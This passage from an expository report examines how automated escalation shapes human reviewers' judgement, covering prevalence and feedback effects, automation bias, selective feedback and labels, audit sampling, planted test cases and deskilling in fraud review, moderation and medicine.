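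With non-smooth galaxies as the targets, the same formulas put the volunteers' sensitivity at about 1.4 in the 90% smooth queue, 1.4 in the mixed queue and 1.2 in the 90% non-smooth queue. Their criterion rose from −0.4 when non-smooth galaxies were rare to 0.2 when they were common. In this experiment, too, the mix mostly changed people's cutoff, but in the opposite direction. The volunteers were more willing to report the rare class, whereas people searching for rare weapons or tumours are less willing to report them.

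### Feedback and expectations

Feedback could explain the difference. In 2018, David Levari and colleagues asked people to sort dots that ranged from blue to purple. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue, an effect the researchers named prevalence-induced concept change. It happens when people get no feedback on their answers. If they learn after each answer whether they were right, they become more reluctant to use the rare category, as in visual search.

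Medical images give similar results. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), online volunteers who received feedback became more cautious about reporting disease in pictures of skin lesions when disease was rare. Without feedback, the effect disappeared and perhaps reversed slightly. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) tested both experts and novices on cancerous blood cells. Both groups grew more cautious with feedback, and neither shifted significantly without it. In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, feedback after every answer was also associated with a larger shift.

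Concept change would predict the galaxy results as well as the test-taker's effect does. The volunteers got no feedback, and "smooth" has a vague boundary, so their idea of it could have shifted. Pesenti and colleagues considered only the test-taker's effect and the prevalence effect, and their data do not separate concept change from the test-taker's effect. The remedy depends on the cause. A reviewer who distrusts a long run of identical answers might trust it after learning how common each class is. If the reviewer's idea of the category has shifted, that information may not be enough, and clear examples of each class might work better.

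The tasks also differ. A screener has to find a knife among other objects and can give up too soon, which is more tempting when most bags are safe. The galaxy was always in the centre of the picture, so people didn't have to search for it.

Feedback cannot be the whole explanation, because radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic even though they seldom learn at once whether they were right. But they already knew from their work that cancer is rare. The galaxy volunteers had no such knowledge, and they had just seen six examples of each class, which may have suggested an even mix. Expectations could therefore explain both results, because people tend to miss a class they know is rare and to see it where it is absent when they expect it to be more common than it is.

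If so, the same lopsided queue could cause different errors in different jobs. Fraud investigators who phone cardholders soon learn how many alerts are genuine, so if most are false, they would tend to be cautious about calling a case fraud. A moderator who never learns the right answers might keep removing a steady share of posts even after the queue has become much cleaner. Nobody has tested this comparison directly. Much of this work can't provide feedback after every case. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security staff who check identity documents, points out that nobody would need a human screener if the right answer were already known.

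### Wrong advice and withheld advice

What the machine shows a reviewer can also influence them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians in American hospitals. Each clinician read nine cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient could have any combination of the three, or none.

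The clinicians decided the first three cases alone. For the other six, they had an AI tool that scored each possible diagnosis from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. For the other 134, they withheld the scores that were mostly wrong and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead. The table compares decisions only on the diagnoses whose scores the second group did not see, so the cases are the same in each column.

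| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Wrong advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without needing it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment but did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the tool's wrong advice brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level but did not reduce undertreatment. Clinicians omitted 42% of needed treatments when the tool deferred, compared with 31% when they worked alone. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more dangerous error in this condition.

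The remaining gap in overall accuracy, 55% against 62%, was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. A simulation would have used 62%, which gives an error rate *e* of 0.38 in the threshold formula instead of 0.45. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, the higher error rate lowers the best threshold from 0.57 to 0.50, so the system should escalate fewer cases than it would using the simulated rate.

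Clinicians may have taken the deferral to mean that the tool had found nothing. To try to prevent this, the researchers made each clinician in that group confirm, before continuing, that a deferral meant the patient might or might not have the condition. Alternatively, the displayed scores may have drawn clinicians' attention to the diagnoses that had scores. A clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia and no score for heart failure may treat only the pneumonia. This could not happen in an earlier conservation experiment by Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues, because people saw either all of the machine's output or none. In that experiment, withholding wrong answers did reduce the harm.

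Experience with similar tools seemed to matter. Among the 78 clinicians who had used a decision support tool in their practice, accuracy recovered completely when the tool withheld its wrong advice, from 52% back to 61%, and the rate of missed treatments was only two points higher than when they worked alone. Among the 181 who had not used one, accuracy recovered from 52% to only 55%, compared with 64% when they worked alone, and the rate of missed treatments rose by 13 points. The experienced clinicians were older and more likely to be physicians, rather than physician assistants or nurse practitioners. Their age might explain the difference, but their profession probably does not, since physicians as a whole recovered by only two points. The subgroups were too small for formal comparisons.

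The order of the cases is a weakness of the experiment. The unaided cases always came first, and missed treatments rose by about ten points in both groups afterwards. Clinicians may have become less willing to treat as the survey went on, which would explain some of that rise. A group that worked without AI throughout would have shown whether this happened. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold. A real system would have to predict which of its answers are wrong, so it would show some bad advice and withhold more good advice than the researchers did.

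### Trusting advice and trusting silence

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice, or the lack of an alert, despite other evidence. Following wrong advice is the familiar form. Wrong scores led the clinicians who saw them both to treat healthy organs and to leave sick ones untreated. Misplaced trust in the lack of an alert is harder to notice. A nurse may not look in on a patient because no alarm has sounded, and an investigator may assume a payment is genuine because the system did not flag it.

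An investigator can reasonably place some trust in the lack of a flag. In the payments example, fraud is rarer among released payments than among all payments, so the lack of a flag is good evidence that a payment is genuine. This trust becomes a bias when the investigator treats that evidence as proof and ignores, say, a cardholder who insists that she never made the purchase.

A system that releases a payment has classified it as low risk, whereas a system that defers a diagnosis gives no assessment. The two can look much the same on a screen because neither shows a warning. Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers may not distinguish them even when shown an explicit message.

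A flag can also act as advice. Under a highest-risk rule, an investigator knows that the system rated the payment as suspicious and can see its score. An investigator can correct a misleading score by phoning the cardholder, but a moderator who sees a score of 0.95 on an ambiguous joke has no one to ask. Under an uncertainty rule, the flag doesn't suggest either answer, so the reviewer has less advice to follow.

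### When people do better on delegated cases

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) found in *Human-AI Collaboration* that people did much better on the cases an AI model delegated to them. Their 196 participants, recruited online, sorted blurred and distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, boat and airplane. One group labelled 20 images knowing that the model had delegated them. Another group labelled delegated images without knowing this, and a control group labelled images drawn at random.

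People who knew about the delegation got 84.5% right, those who did not know got 83.7%, and the control group got 67.1%. The AI model would have been right on 60% of the delegated images. Together, the model and the people who knew about the delegation got 80.0% right, compared with 75.8% for the model alone. By my calculation from these figures, the model delegated about one image in six.

Most of the gap between 67% and 84% probably comes from which images each group saw. The model used the method from Raghu and colleagues, so the delegated images were hard for the machine but fairly easy for people, while the control group saw random ones. Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to confidence, because participants with delegated images felt surer of their abilities. But they measured confidence after the task, and easier images would make people both more accurate and more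 confident.

The two delegation groups are the better test of the assumption because they labelled the same kind of images and differed only in what they knew. Their accuracy was almost identical, so knowing that a machine had passed on an image neither helped nor harmed in this simple task. This is compatible with the other experiments, because the 16 categories were equally common in the full set of images, leaving no obvious majority class to unsettle people as in the galaxy study, and people did not see the kind of partial advice that the clinicians saw.

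### Ten minutes at a screen

The experiments with AI were all short. Pesenti and colleagues expected volunteers to finish 150 galaxies in about ten minutes, or at most four seconds each. The photograph task also took about ten minutes, and the clinicians typically spent 20 minutes on their nine cases. A moderator may see more cases than that in a morning, and has weeks to form a view of what the queue usually contains.

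Only the clinicians judged cases from their own profession. The other participants had no training in the task and little at stake beyond a small payment or bonus. Neither the galaxy volunteers nor the people sorting photographs learned whether their answers were right, and Jabbour and colleagues describe no feedback to the clinicians during the survey. The experiments therefore model content moderation better than fraud review.

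Unlike the others, the mammography study examined experts at their normal work over many months, but no machine decided which patients they saw. A bank or platform could adapt its method by inserting the same cases, with known answers, into both a flagged queue and a random stream, and comparing how its reviewers decide them. Evans and colleagues proposed inserting known cases routinely to check the quality of screening. They had to invent names and records for each patient and keep the results out of the official files, which would be easier for a payment or a post.

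## What can be learned when only flagged cases come back?

Reviewers learn from the cases that reach them and from what they later find out about those cases, and an escalation rule limits both. Psychologists call the result selective feedback, meaning that a person learns the true outcome only for cases that an earlier decision selected. An employer never finds out how rejected applicants would have done in the job, and a fraud investigator phones only the cardholders whose payments got high fraud scores.

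### One model, two impressions

Suppose the card company moves from setting A to setting B without changing its fraud model. Investigators used to open 1,000 payments a day and find 150 frauds. Now they open 200 and find 100. The model misses 100 frauds a day instead of 50, but the investigators see none of these. They see only that half of its alerts are right instead of 15%, so the model seems to them to have improved greatly.

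The setting also affects what investigators learn about fraud. The 800 payments that only setting A flags contain 50 frauds, or one in 16. These frauds have lower scores than the others investigators see, so they probably look more like ordinary purchases. Investigators in setting B see only the 100 frauds with the highest scores. After a few months they could reasonably conclude that fraud is usually obvious, and a colleague who learned the job there would have handled few subtle cases.

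A rule that sends people the cases the model is least sure of makes the model look less accurate than it is. Moderators, for example, get the comments that the model gives about a 50% chance of breaking the rules. If the model is well calibrated, it will be wrong on about half of these, whichever label it chooses. A moderator who judged the model by this queue would think it no better than a coin toss, even if it were right on 99% of the comments it handled itself.

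A listed-type rule gives a fairer picture of the listed types. A user who must approve every shell command sees harmful ones at the rate the agent proposes them, but they are so rare that the user gets little practice at recognising them. The user also learns nothing about the file edits that run without a prompt.

Reviewers don't see the released cases under any of these rules. Some of those cases come back through disputed charges, user reports and complaints, but only if someone noticed a problem.

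### Why confidence survives

In 1978, the decision researchers Einhorn and Hogarth tried to explain why people, including experts, are very confident in judgements that studies have found to be poor. Their argument, summarised in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), is that people assess their judgement by its results but seldom see how the cases they rejected would have turned out. Good results among the cases they accept can come from things other than skill. If 80% of applicants could do a job, an employer who hired by drawing lots would be happy with four hires in five. An employer who takes only the top few of many applicants will also do better than average, even if the ranking is only slightly better than chance.

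Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. Those customers do tip well, perhaps because of the service. In a formal model that combined these influences, people could develop and keep high confidence in poor judgement under a wide range of conditions.

The same could happen to a moderator when 90% of the posts in their queue are harmful, because removing every post would be right nine times in ten. If few authors appealed, the moderator might never discover that reading the posts had not made their decisions more accurate.

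Selective feedback does not always make decisions worse. Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007), in *Constructivist Coding*, found that it did not impair performance. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) describes the experiment in *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning*. Sixty-four people learned to pick profitable companies from four numbers about each one, such as the size of its staff. Half of the companies were profitable. One group saw 120 companies in training and found out whether each was profitable. The other group saw 240 but found out only about those they picked, so the groups differed less in the amount of feedback they got than in the number of companies they saw. Both groups then judged 60 more companies without feedback.

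In the test, the group with full feedback picked 52% of the companies, and the group with selective feedback picked 33%. If half of the companies are profitable, picking 33% means missing at least a third of the profitable ones, however good the picks are. Overall performance can stay the same because fewer bad picks make up for the extra misses. That would be a bad trade in fraud review, where a miss costs far more than a false alarm.

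Elwin and colleagues explain the caution by what they call constructivist coding, in which people fill in the outcomes they did not see with the outcomes they expected. They therefore remember a rejected company as an unprofitable one. Ghaffarzadegan simulated the consequences with a learner who moves a cutoff slightly after every mistake. With full feedback, bad picks raise the cutoff and missed opportunities lower it, so it settles near the best position. If the learner assumes that every rejection was right, the cutoff only rises, and the learner picks fewer and fewer cases. Card companies fill in outcomes in a similar way when they record an undisputed payment as genuine.

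Assuming that rejected cases are bad should do the least damage when good cases are rare, because most rejected cases are then bad. In *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012) tested sets in which 20%, 50% or 80% of cases were good. People with full feedback performed best, but after 300 learning trials the difference was small. When 50% or 80% of cases were good, people who got feedback only after saying yes said yes too seldom. When 20% were good, they ended up saying yes about as often as people with full feedback, but took longer to do so.

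Fraud is far rarer than 20%. An investigator in setting A who assumes that a released payment is genuine will be wrong about once in 2,000 payments. Those errors still add up to 50 frauds a day, a quarter of the total, so the investigator can be right about nearly every payment and still badly misjudge how much fraud gets through.

People differ in how they handle the missing outcomes. In recent classification experiments, many participants behaved as if they assumed the cases they rejected would have turned out badly. Almost as many seemed to reason from a general model of the task, which let them correct for the missing outcomes.

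Selective feedback can also keep people from correcting a belief that was wrong from the start. In the recruitment experiments in *Living and Learning* (2012), participants kept their incorrect beliefs about applicants when they were trying to perform well. They hired relatively few people, in line with their beliefs, which the results then seemed to confirm. When the task was to learn, participants hired more applicants, saw a more representative sample and revised their beliefs.

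### When a machine picks the sample

The recruiters could correct their beliefs because they controlled whom they hired, but an investigator cannot phone the cardholder about a payment that was never flagged. Only the people who set the escalation threshold can widen the sample of payments that investigators see, and they may not be the people whose beliefs need correcting.

Some jobs also resemble these experiments more than others. Investigators who phone every cardholder in the queue get full feedback on flagged payments and almost none on the rest, whatever they decide. A permission prompt is closer to the hiring task, because users may see what a command does if they approve it but never learn whether a command they refused was harmless. But users approve nearly every command, so they miss few outcomes by refusing.

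In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) studied people whose information a computer had selected. Participants estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers that were on the same side of 100 as their guess, and others only if there were fewer than three of these. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start.

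For example, suppose the first number is 130 and the participant guesses "above". The other five are 110, 130, 150, 70 and 50. The computer shows the first three and leaves out the 70 and 50. The four visible numbers average 130. A careful participant would realise that both missing numbers are below 100, count each as 70, and answer 110. The true average is about 107.

Many participants averaged only the numbers they could see. Others corrected for the missing ones, and few people with a consistent approach fell in between. More participants ignored the missing numbers when the arithmetic was harder, even though those numbers were no harder to work out. An on-screen reminder to think about the missing numbers cut this neglect by about half. Enke concludes that for many people the missing numbers did not come to mind at all.

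This experiment is the closest of the group to a review queue, but unlike most reviewers, its participants knew exactly how the computer chose what to show and could work out roughly what was missing. A bank could give investigators some of this information by displaying how many payments the system released that day and an estimate of how many were fraudulent. The bank would first have to check some of those payments to produce the estimate.

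### Standards that widen as targets become rare

A machine that changes the mix of cases reviewers see can also change what they count as harmful. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports such shifts in seven studies. In one of them, people began to call purple dots blue when blue dots became rare.

The effect persisted even when the researchers told participants that blue dots would definitely become rarer, or paid them to keep their standard constant. It reversed when blue dots became more common. It also appeared in judgements unrelated to colour. In one study, participants acted as members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. When unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

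If a platform's classifier gets better at removing threats before any moderator sees them, moderators will find fewer threats in their queue and may start to remove angry remarks that they would once have left online. If the platform then trains its next classifier on their decisions, the stricter standard will apply to every post, though nobody chose it. The platform might not notice the change, because the number of removals could stay level while the removed posts became milder.

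Feedback reverses the shift. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) suggest an explanation in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. People without feedback notice that they are saying "blue" less often and suspect that they are missing some blue dots. People with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now purple dots they called blue, so they become more careful about saying it.

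People who learned caution from feedback could stay cautious after the feedback stopped. When Lyu and colleagues repeated the dot experiment, those who had the feedback session first remained cautious in the next session, which had no feedback. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reports the same for novices who learned to judge blood cells with feedback while cancerous cells were rare. They then judged 120 cells without feedback, half of them cancerous, and showed no sign of becoming less cautious. Fraud investigators who learned the job when most alerts were false might be similarly slow to adjust if fraud rose and they could no longer reach the cardholders.

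### Selective labels

A company that trains or tests software on reviewed cases has the same gap in its data. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, give the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. The records therefore cannot show directly whether an algorithm would have been right to release someone the judge detained. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general difficulty that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve.

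In the bail example, outcomes come from the people the judge released, while in a review queue they come mostly from the flagged cases. A child-protection hotline is closer to a review queue, because staff learn whether a child was at risk only if they look into the call. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated this kind of gap in the outcome data. A model that predicted the staff's decisions was unaffected, since every decision is on record. All the methods that relied on outcomes became less accurate, especially the learning-to-defer method from *Predict Responsibly*.

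Flagged cases cannot reveal how much fraud the company misses. In setting A, the stream contains 200 frauds and the company catches 150 of them, or 75%. If the stream contained another 450 frauds that all looked like ordinary purchases and got low scores, the company would catch only 23% of the fraud. The queue would still have 1,000 alerts, 150 frauds and 15% precision, so even better investigators could not find the difference by analyzing the alerts more carefully.

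Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of cases. This requires that the records include everything that influenced both the selection and the outcome, and that every kind of case had some chance of selection. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the second condition rarely holds, because people will always decide some easy cases the same way, and the outcomes of those cases never enter the data.

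Judges may respond to something in the courtroom that nobody writes down. When that happens, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers. It obtains exact answers by assuming that both conditions hold. With an escalation threshold, the company knows exactly why the software flagged a payment, so no hidden impression influenced the selection. But payments below the cutoff had no chance of being selected, so there are no reviewed payments in that range to reweight.

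If the company switched its threshold at random between settings A and B from day to day, it would learn on setting A days that the 800 payments between the two cutoffs contain about 50 frauds. Those are about half of the frauds that setting B misses, and the company would still know nothing about the 50 that both settings miss. Researchers who compare strict and lenient judges have the same difficulty, since they can learn only about defendants whom the most lenient judge would release.

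### Five hundred random checks a day

An audit sample can provide the rest of the missing information. The company picks released cases at random and has a person check them for anything the system missed. Every released case has a known chance of being picked, so the results apply to released cases as a whole.

Finding missed frauds takes many checks. In setting A, 50 of the 99,000 released payments are fraudulent. If investigators audit 500 released payments a day, they will find on average 500 × 50 / 99,000, or about 0.25 frauds a day, or one every four days. At $5 a check, the audits cost $2,500 a day, half as much as the regular queue. If each fraud found saves $100, the audits save only about $25 a day, so they make sense only to measure what the system misses.

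On most days the company will find no fraud in its audits, but one such day is weak evidence that little fraud is being missed. If the true rate of fraud among released payments is *r*, the chance of finding none in *n* audits is (1 − *r*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, so after a clean sample the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 3/*n*. For 500 audits, that limit is 0.6%, or nearly 600 missed frauds a day, four times as many as the company catches. Lowering the limit to 50 a day would take about 12 clean days in a row.

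An accurate estimate takes much longer. The random error in a count of rare events is roughly the square root of the count, so the company needs about 100 finds to estimate the rate to within 20%. At one find every four days, that would take 13 months, and the fraudsters would probably have changed their methods by then.

Audits are much better at detecting a large change. On the imagined day with 450 additional frauds, the released payments contain 500 instead of 50. If that continued for a week, auditors would find about 18 frauds instead of two, although nothing in the regular queue had changed. A company that cannot afford a precise estimate may still want a small daily audit to detect large increases in fraud.

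Larger systems need larger audits. Anthropic's monitors examine at least 50 million transcripts of its own agents a week, judging by the share they flag. If people read 500 unflagged transcripts and found nothing harmful, up to 0.6% of the rest, or about 300,000 a week, could still be harmful. The real number may be far lower, but an audit of that size could not show it.

The calculations also assume that auditors make no mistakes. If they wrongly called one genuine payment in 1,000 fraudulent, they would report a false fraud every two days, twice as often as a real one. Phoning the cardholder would catch most of these errors, but a moderator who audits posts has no comparable check. Auditors will also miss some harmful cases because they are so rare in the sample. If they missed 30% of the frauds, as the radiologists did with cancers in the clinic, the company would estimate 35 missed frauds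 a day instead of 50.

### Looking harder near the cutoff

A company can find more misses with the same number of audits by concentrating on the released cases that seem most suspicious. To keep the estimate fair, it has to weight each miss it finds by the number of payments that the audited payment represents. Suppose 9,000 of the released payments score just below the cutoff and contain 40 of the missed frauds, while the other 90,000 contain the remaining 10. The table compares three ways of dividing 500 daily audits between the two groups.

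| Daily audits near the cutoff | Daily audits elsewhere | Frauds found in 30 days | Typical error in the estimate of 50 missed frauds a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (purely random) | 455 | 8 | 18 |
| 200 | 300 | 28 | 13 |
| 400 | 100 | 54 | 18 |

Putting 400 of the 500 audits near the cutoff finds seven times as many frauds as random sampling, but it doesn't make the estimated daily total more accurate. The other 90,000 payments get only 100 audits, so a single fraud found among them would add 30 to the estimate, and whether one turns up in a given month is mostly luck. Putting 200 audits near the cutoff and 300 elsewhere reduces the typical error to 13 frauds a day. Random sampling would need about twice as many audits to be as accurate.

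The best division of audits therefore depends on what the company wants. Examples for training investigators or the model are easiest to find near the cutoff, but estimating the total requires plenty of checks elsewhere. If the company audited only near the cutoff, it would find the most frauds, but it would never learn about the other ten, or about a new scam that the model scored as harmless. Choosing a division also requires guessing where the misses are, so it is safer to keep some audits purely random.

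Weighting can also reflect how much harm a miss does. Meta has estimated how much rule-breaking content people see on Facebook by having reviewers label a sample of views, so a post with a million views is far more likely to be sampled than a post with ten. This gives a good estimate of what users are exposed to, but it gives little information about threats sent to a small group, which may do serious harm with few views.

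### Planted test cases

A planted test case is an unlabeled case, mixed into a reviewer's normal work, whose answer the company already knows. Airports plant test cases through threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and notifies the screener afterwards. Anthropic's experiment on dangerous commands used the same idea.

Test cases measure how well reviewers catch harmful cases, and they require far fewer checks than an audit because the company decides how many harmful cases to include. If a team catches 80 of 100 planted frauds, its true catch rate is probably between 72% and 88%. Measuring one investigator that accurately would take about five months at one planted case per working day. Test cases can also be used to adjust an audit's count for frauds the auditors miss. If auditors catch 70% of the frauds planted among released payments,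 the company can divide the number of real frauds they find by 0.7 to estimate how many the audited payments contained.

Planted cases can improve performance as well as measure it. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments that inserted short blocks with many targets and immediate feedback between long blocks with few targets and no feedback. People became more willing to report targets, and this carried over into the long blocks. However, in a mammography task, exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people report cancer too readily.

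Frequent test cases can therefore inflate users' scores. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous and a company plants a dangerous command in one of every 100 prompts, users will see dangerous commands about 100 times as often as they would without the tests. They may become more alert, which is useful, but their scores will then overstate how well they would do without the tests. Evans and colleagues avoided this in their mammography study by adding the test cases slowly.

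Having moderators judge old cases again can also show whether standards have drifted. A platform could show moderators some of the posts they judged a year earlier and compare the two sets of decisions. If they now remove angry remarks that they used to leave online, either the written rules or the moderators' reading of them has changed. The platform should find out which before it trains a classifier on their latest decisions.

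A company can also plant known frauds among the cases going into the software and count how many the software misses. This works well for known types of fraud. But software that catches every planted case could still miss 50 real ones a day, because the test leaves out any type that the company has never caught and customers have never reported.

### Letting suspect cases through

Audits of released cases cannot show how often a system wrongly blocks something. Sometimes the only way to find out is to let a few suspect cases through and see what happens. Einhorn and Hogarth propose this experiment for the waiter, who could give good service to some customers he expects to tip badly and poor service to some he expects to tip well. He would learn whether his predictions were any good, but if they were, he would lose some tips.

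A card company can easily estimate the cost of letting through some of the payments it would normally refuse. Suppose its blocking rules refuse 1,000 payments a day, 900 of them fraudulent. If it lets through ten a day at random, about nine will be fraudulent, and at $100 each it will lose about $900 a day. After 30 days it will have 300 outcomes, enough to estimate the share of fraud among refused payments to within three or four percentage points. Phoning the ten cardholders instead would cost about $50 a day, so releasing the payments makes sense only if a call cannot establish whether they are fraudulent.

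Loans are a better candidate, because nobody can tell by phone whether an applicant would have repaid. Lenders sometimes approve a small random share of the applicants they would normally refuse, and accept the losses to get better data. The choice has to be random and secret, or people with bad intentions could learn how to get into the group.

The method is unacceptable where the harm falls on someone who has not agreed to it. A child-protection hotline cannot ignore serious calls just to see whether the children come to harm, and a platform should not leave credible threats online as an experiment. It is safer to have a second expert judge each case without seeing the first decision, though both experts may make the same mistake.

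A company that uses software agents could find out what refused commands would have done, without risking damage, by running a sample of them on a copy of the project in an isolated virtual machine. In Wu and colleagues' example of a command that deletes old build files, this test would show whether the source code survived. Testing a command that sends an email or changes a live database would also require a realistic imitation of the outside service.

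## Do reviewers lose the skill that exceptions require?

Audits and planted test cases can show how well reviewers judge cases now. How well the same people judge them in five years will depend partly on how much practice the automated system leaves them. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained how automation can take that practice away where people need it most.

### Bainbridge's argument

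Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, where operators control temperatures, flows and pressures. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators the rest, which Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". These include taking over when something goes wrong.

An operator who controls a process by hand every day learns to bring it to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Once a machine controls the process, the operator gets no practice and may gradually become a beginner again. But operators usually have to take over because the process is misbehaving, which requires more skill than usual.

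People lose skill at diagnosis in the same way. They recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they build it up by trying things and seeing the results. Classroom teaching can't replace that experience. Watching the machine is also poor practice, because even a highly motivated person can't attend for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

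Bainbridge also feared that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

The argument that reviewers lose skill applies best to rare exceptions. A plant operator may go months without taking over from the automation, whereas a fraud investigator decides cases all day. The investigator risks losing only the ability to judge the kinds of payment that no longer come up for review.

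### Lost skill, missing skill and a lost thread

Suppose the card company's fraud model breaks down one afternoon, and three investigators have to find fraud in the raw list of payments. All three do badly. One did this work ten years ago and has forgotten how. Another joined last year and has only seen alerts. The third knows how but has not followed the day's payments, so doesn't know that a big sale has made large purchases normal.

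Deskilling describes both the veteran, who has lost a skill and needs practice, and the recruit, who never acquired it and needs training. The third investigator has only lost track of the current situation, and an hour with the day's records might be enough to catch up. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand often came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A user who returns to a coding agent's permission prompt after an hour away also needs to catch up, but may answer within seconds.

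A company can't tell from error rates alone whether reviewers have lost skill or lack the time and background to judge a case. It could give them more of both to see whether their accuracy recovers, and compare experienced reviewers' results with their own earlier ones. It would also have to rule out automation bias and lack of effort, since a reviewer who can judge a case well may not bother if a machine usually does it.

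### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 as part of a trial. The centres used the tool on some days and not on others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

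In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the tool. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The two periods differed in other ways. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, so the doctors were busier and may have seen different patients. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, but the reason for the examination was unknown in over a third of cases. The biggest drop, of 12 points, came at the centre with the highest initial rate, and part of that drop may have been a return to normal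 after an unusually good spell.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the tool, less often than they had without any help before the tool arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors' unaided detection had declined and the tool made up only part of the loss. But the rates with and without the tool would also both be low if patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, which is a further reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill.

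Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that these doctors, who averaged nearly 28 years' experience, were still using regularly. Budzyń and colleagues similarly argue that the doctors' skills were unlikely to drift for unrelated reasons in so short a period. Reduced effort fits the timing better, and they suggest that doctors used to the tool may be less motivated and less focused without it.

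Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, suggested instead that doctors who can rely on the tool to spot polyps may shift their attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. The original study has no data on most of those other parts, so it cannot show whether anything else improved. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for better trials.

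A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with an AI tool. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
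|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the tool's removal differed significantly from its rate at the start. However, the margin of error for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a lasting fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors had gained well over a year of ordinary experience by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

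Both results could be right. The Polish doctors still used the tool on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may fade once doctors no longer have the tool. That would fit a loss of effort better than a loss of skill.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of deskilling other than the Polish study. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at it improved. The study covered one centre, and the tool's developers were among the researchers.

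In all these studies, the doctors still examined every patient from start to finish. Exception handling removes whole cases from a person's work, so reviewers could lose more practice than they would with a tool that marks spots on a screen.

### Pilots and accountants

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, summarise the evidence from aviation. In a 2014 simulator study, Stephen Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots who relied on automation kept their hand-flying skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display. This is worrying for reviewers, whose work is nearly all thinking. Earlier research on skill retention also found that unused cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones.

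Hand-flying skill fades too, though. Among 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew a manual approach. Both studies tested pilots at a single point in their careers, so neither shows how much skill any pilot had lost.

A 2018 study described in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* shows the effect of a much longer break more clearly. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, and his team studied accountants who had used an automated system (without AI) for more than ten years. When the accountants lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Unlike the Polish doctors, who had kept practising, they had gone without practice for years.

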